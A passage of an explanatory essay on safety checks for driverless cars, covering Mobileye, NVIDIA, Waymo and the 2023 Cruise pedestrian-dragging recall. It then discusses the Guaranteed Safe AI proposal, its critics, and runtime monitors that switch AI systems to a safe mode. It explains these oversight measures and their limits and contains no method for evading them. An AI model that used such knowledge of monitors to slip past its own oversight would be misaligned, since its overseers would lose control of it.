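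Mobileye (2024) also describes a design with three subsystems. A primary system proposes a path, a guardian checks whether it is acceptable, and a fallback supplies another path if the guardian rejects it. The car can follow a bad path only if at least two of the three are wrong. For example, if the primary system proposes a bad path, the car will still follow a safe one unless the guardian accepts the bad path or the fallback also fails. Simplex has the same structure, but its monitor and fallback must be trusted, whereas Mobileye's design tolerates a mistake in any one subsystem.

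For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA (2026) describes two sets of driving software that run in parallel. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, and a conventional set, built on the company's Halos safety system, provides redundancy and guardrails. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the January 2026 launch that an evaluator selects the network when confidence in its ability to drive safely is high and otherwise returns to the conventional software. The system is driver assistance, so a person must still supervise it. The announcement does not give the evaluator's switching condition, and a confidence score from another network would offer much weaker protection than a proved stopping distance.

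Waymo's driverless cars check each generated path on board, but the company does not publish the rules they use, so outsiders have to judge their safety mainly from results. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless operation, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. This is strong evidence about serious crashes overall but weak evidence about deaths alone, because at the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over that distance.

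None of these companies has published a complete proof for its car. Like the research systems, their cars combine a learned driver with separate checks, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the checking relies on mathematics and how much on testing.

### A hazard after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

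Here the fallback of moving out of traffic caused much of the harm, although it is normally sensible after a minor collision. A rule about keeping distance would not have helped, because the distance was already zero. In the car's proof, every run starts inside the safety envelope, so the theorem does not cover any state after a collision. Engineers need a separate specification for those states, such as "after hitting anything that may be a person, do not move until someone has checked under the car".

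The incident also exposed a weakness in regulation based on monitoring and reporting. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A regulator who relies on the manufacturer's data needs a way to check it.

Other hazards involve no collision. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. A car can do this while keeping a safe distance from everything it detects. The law requires it to stop because a child may step out from behind the bus, and a distance formula does not account for a child the sensors have not yet detected.

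### Extending the approach to general AI

Some researchers want to use the same method for AI systems of every kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding three components to a powerful system. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a stated harm is at most one in a million.

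In the running example, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking and acceleration, the specification is that the distance never falls below zero, and the verifier is a theorem prover. For an AI system that answers questions about biology or runs a company's computers, the world model would have to include cells, software, markets and people.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can verify such a model. A proof is about symbols and cannot show that they match the physical world. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pathogen, involve processes too complicated to model accurately. Even with the right equations, a prediction needs measurements of the present state, and nobody can measure every relevant fact about a human body, let alone a society. The difficulty arises even in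 simple cases such as the car, whose state has only two numbers but whose guarantee can fail on ice.

Supporters of the proposal, such as Nora Ammann (2025) in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept that the guarantee is relative to a model. Engineers rely on imperfect models to design bridges and aircraft, and an inexact model can be useful if it includes its own uncertainty. The car's engineers include this uncertainty by assuming that the brakes may deliver any deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s². A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe mode when they differ.

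This works well when the uncertainty is narrow enough to leave some useful actions. To allow for weak brakes, the car gives up about 11 m of road. A cautious model of how people might use a chemistry answer would have to include the worst reader, and might then rule out most answers. RSS has the same problem in a milder form.

Monitoring also needs early signs of trouble and a safe state the system can switch to. When the car's brakes are weak, a monitor can detect it from the car's speed within a fraction of a second, and the car may still have room to stop. If an AI system gives somebody the missing step in making a weapon, the first sign may come months later, and switching off the system will not take the information back.

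The proofs may become the easier part, now that coding agents can help build competitive verifiers such as Vibecheck, but faster proofs do not provide a better model of the world or a formula for harm. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems that, unlike a general assistant talking to millions of strangers, have a limited set of actions and known physical effects. The controller of a power station is one example.
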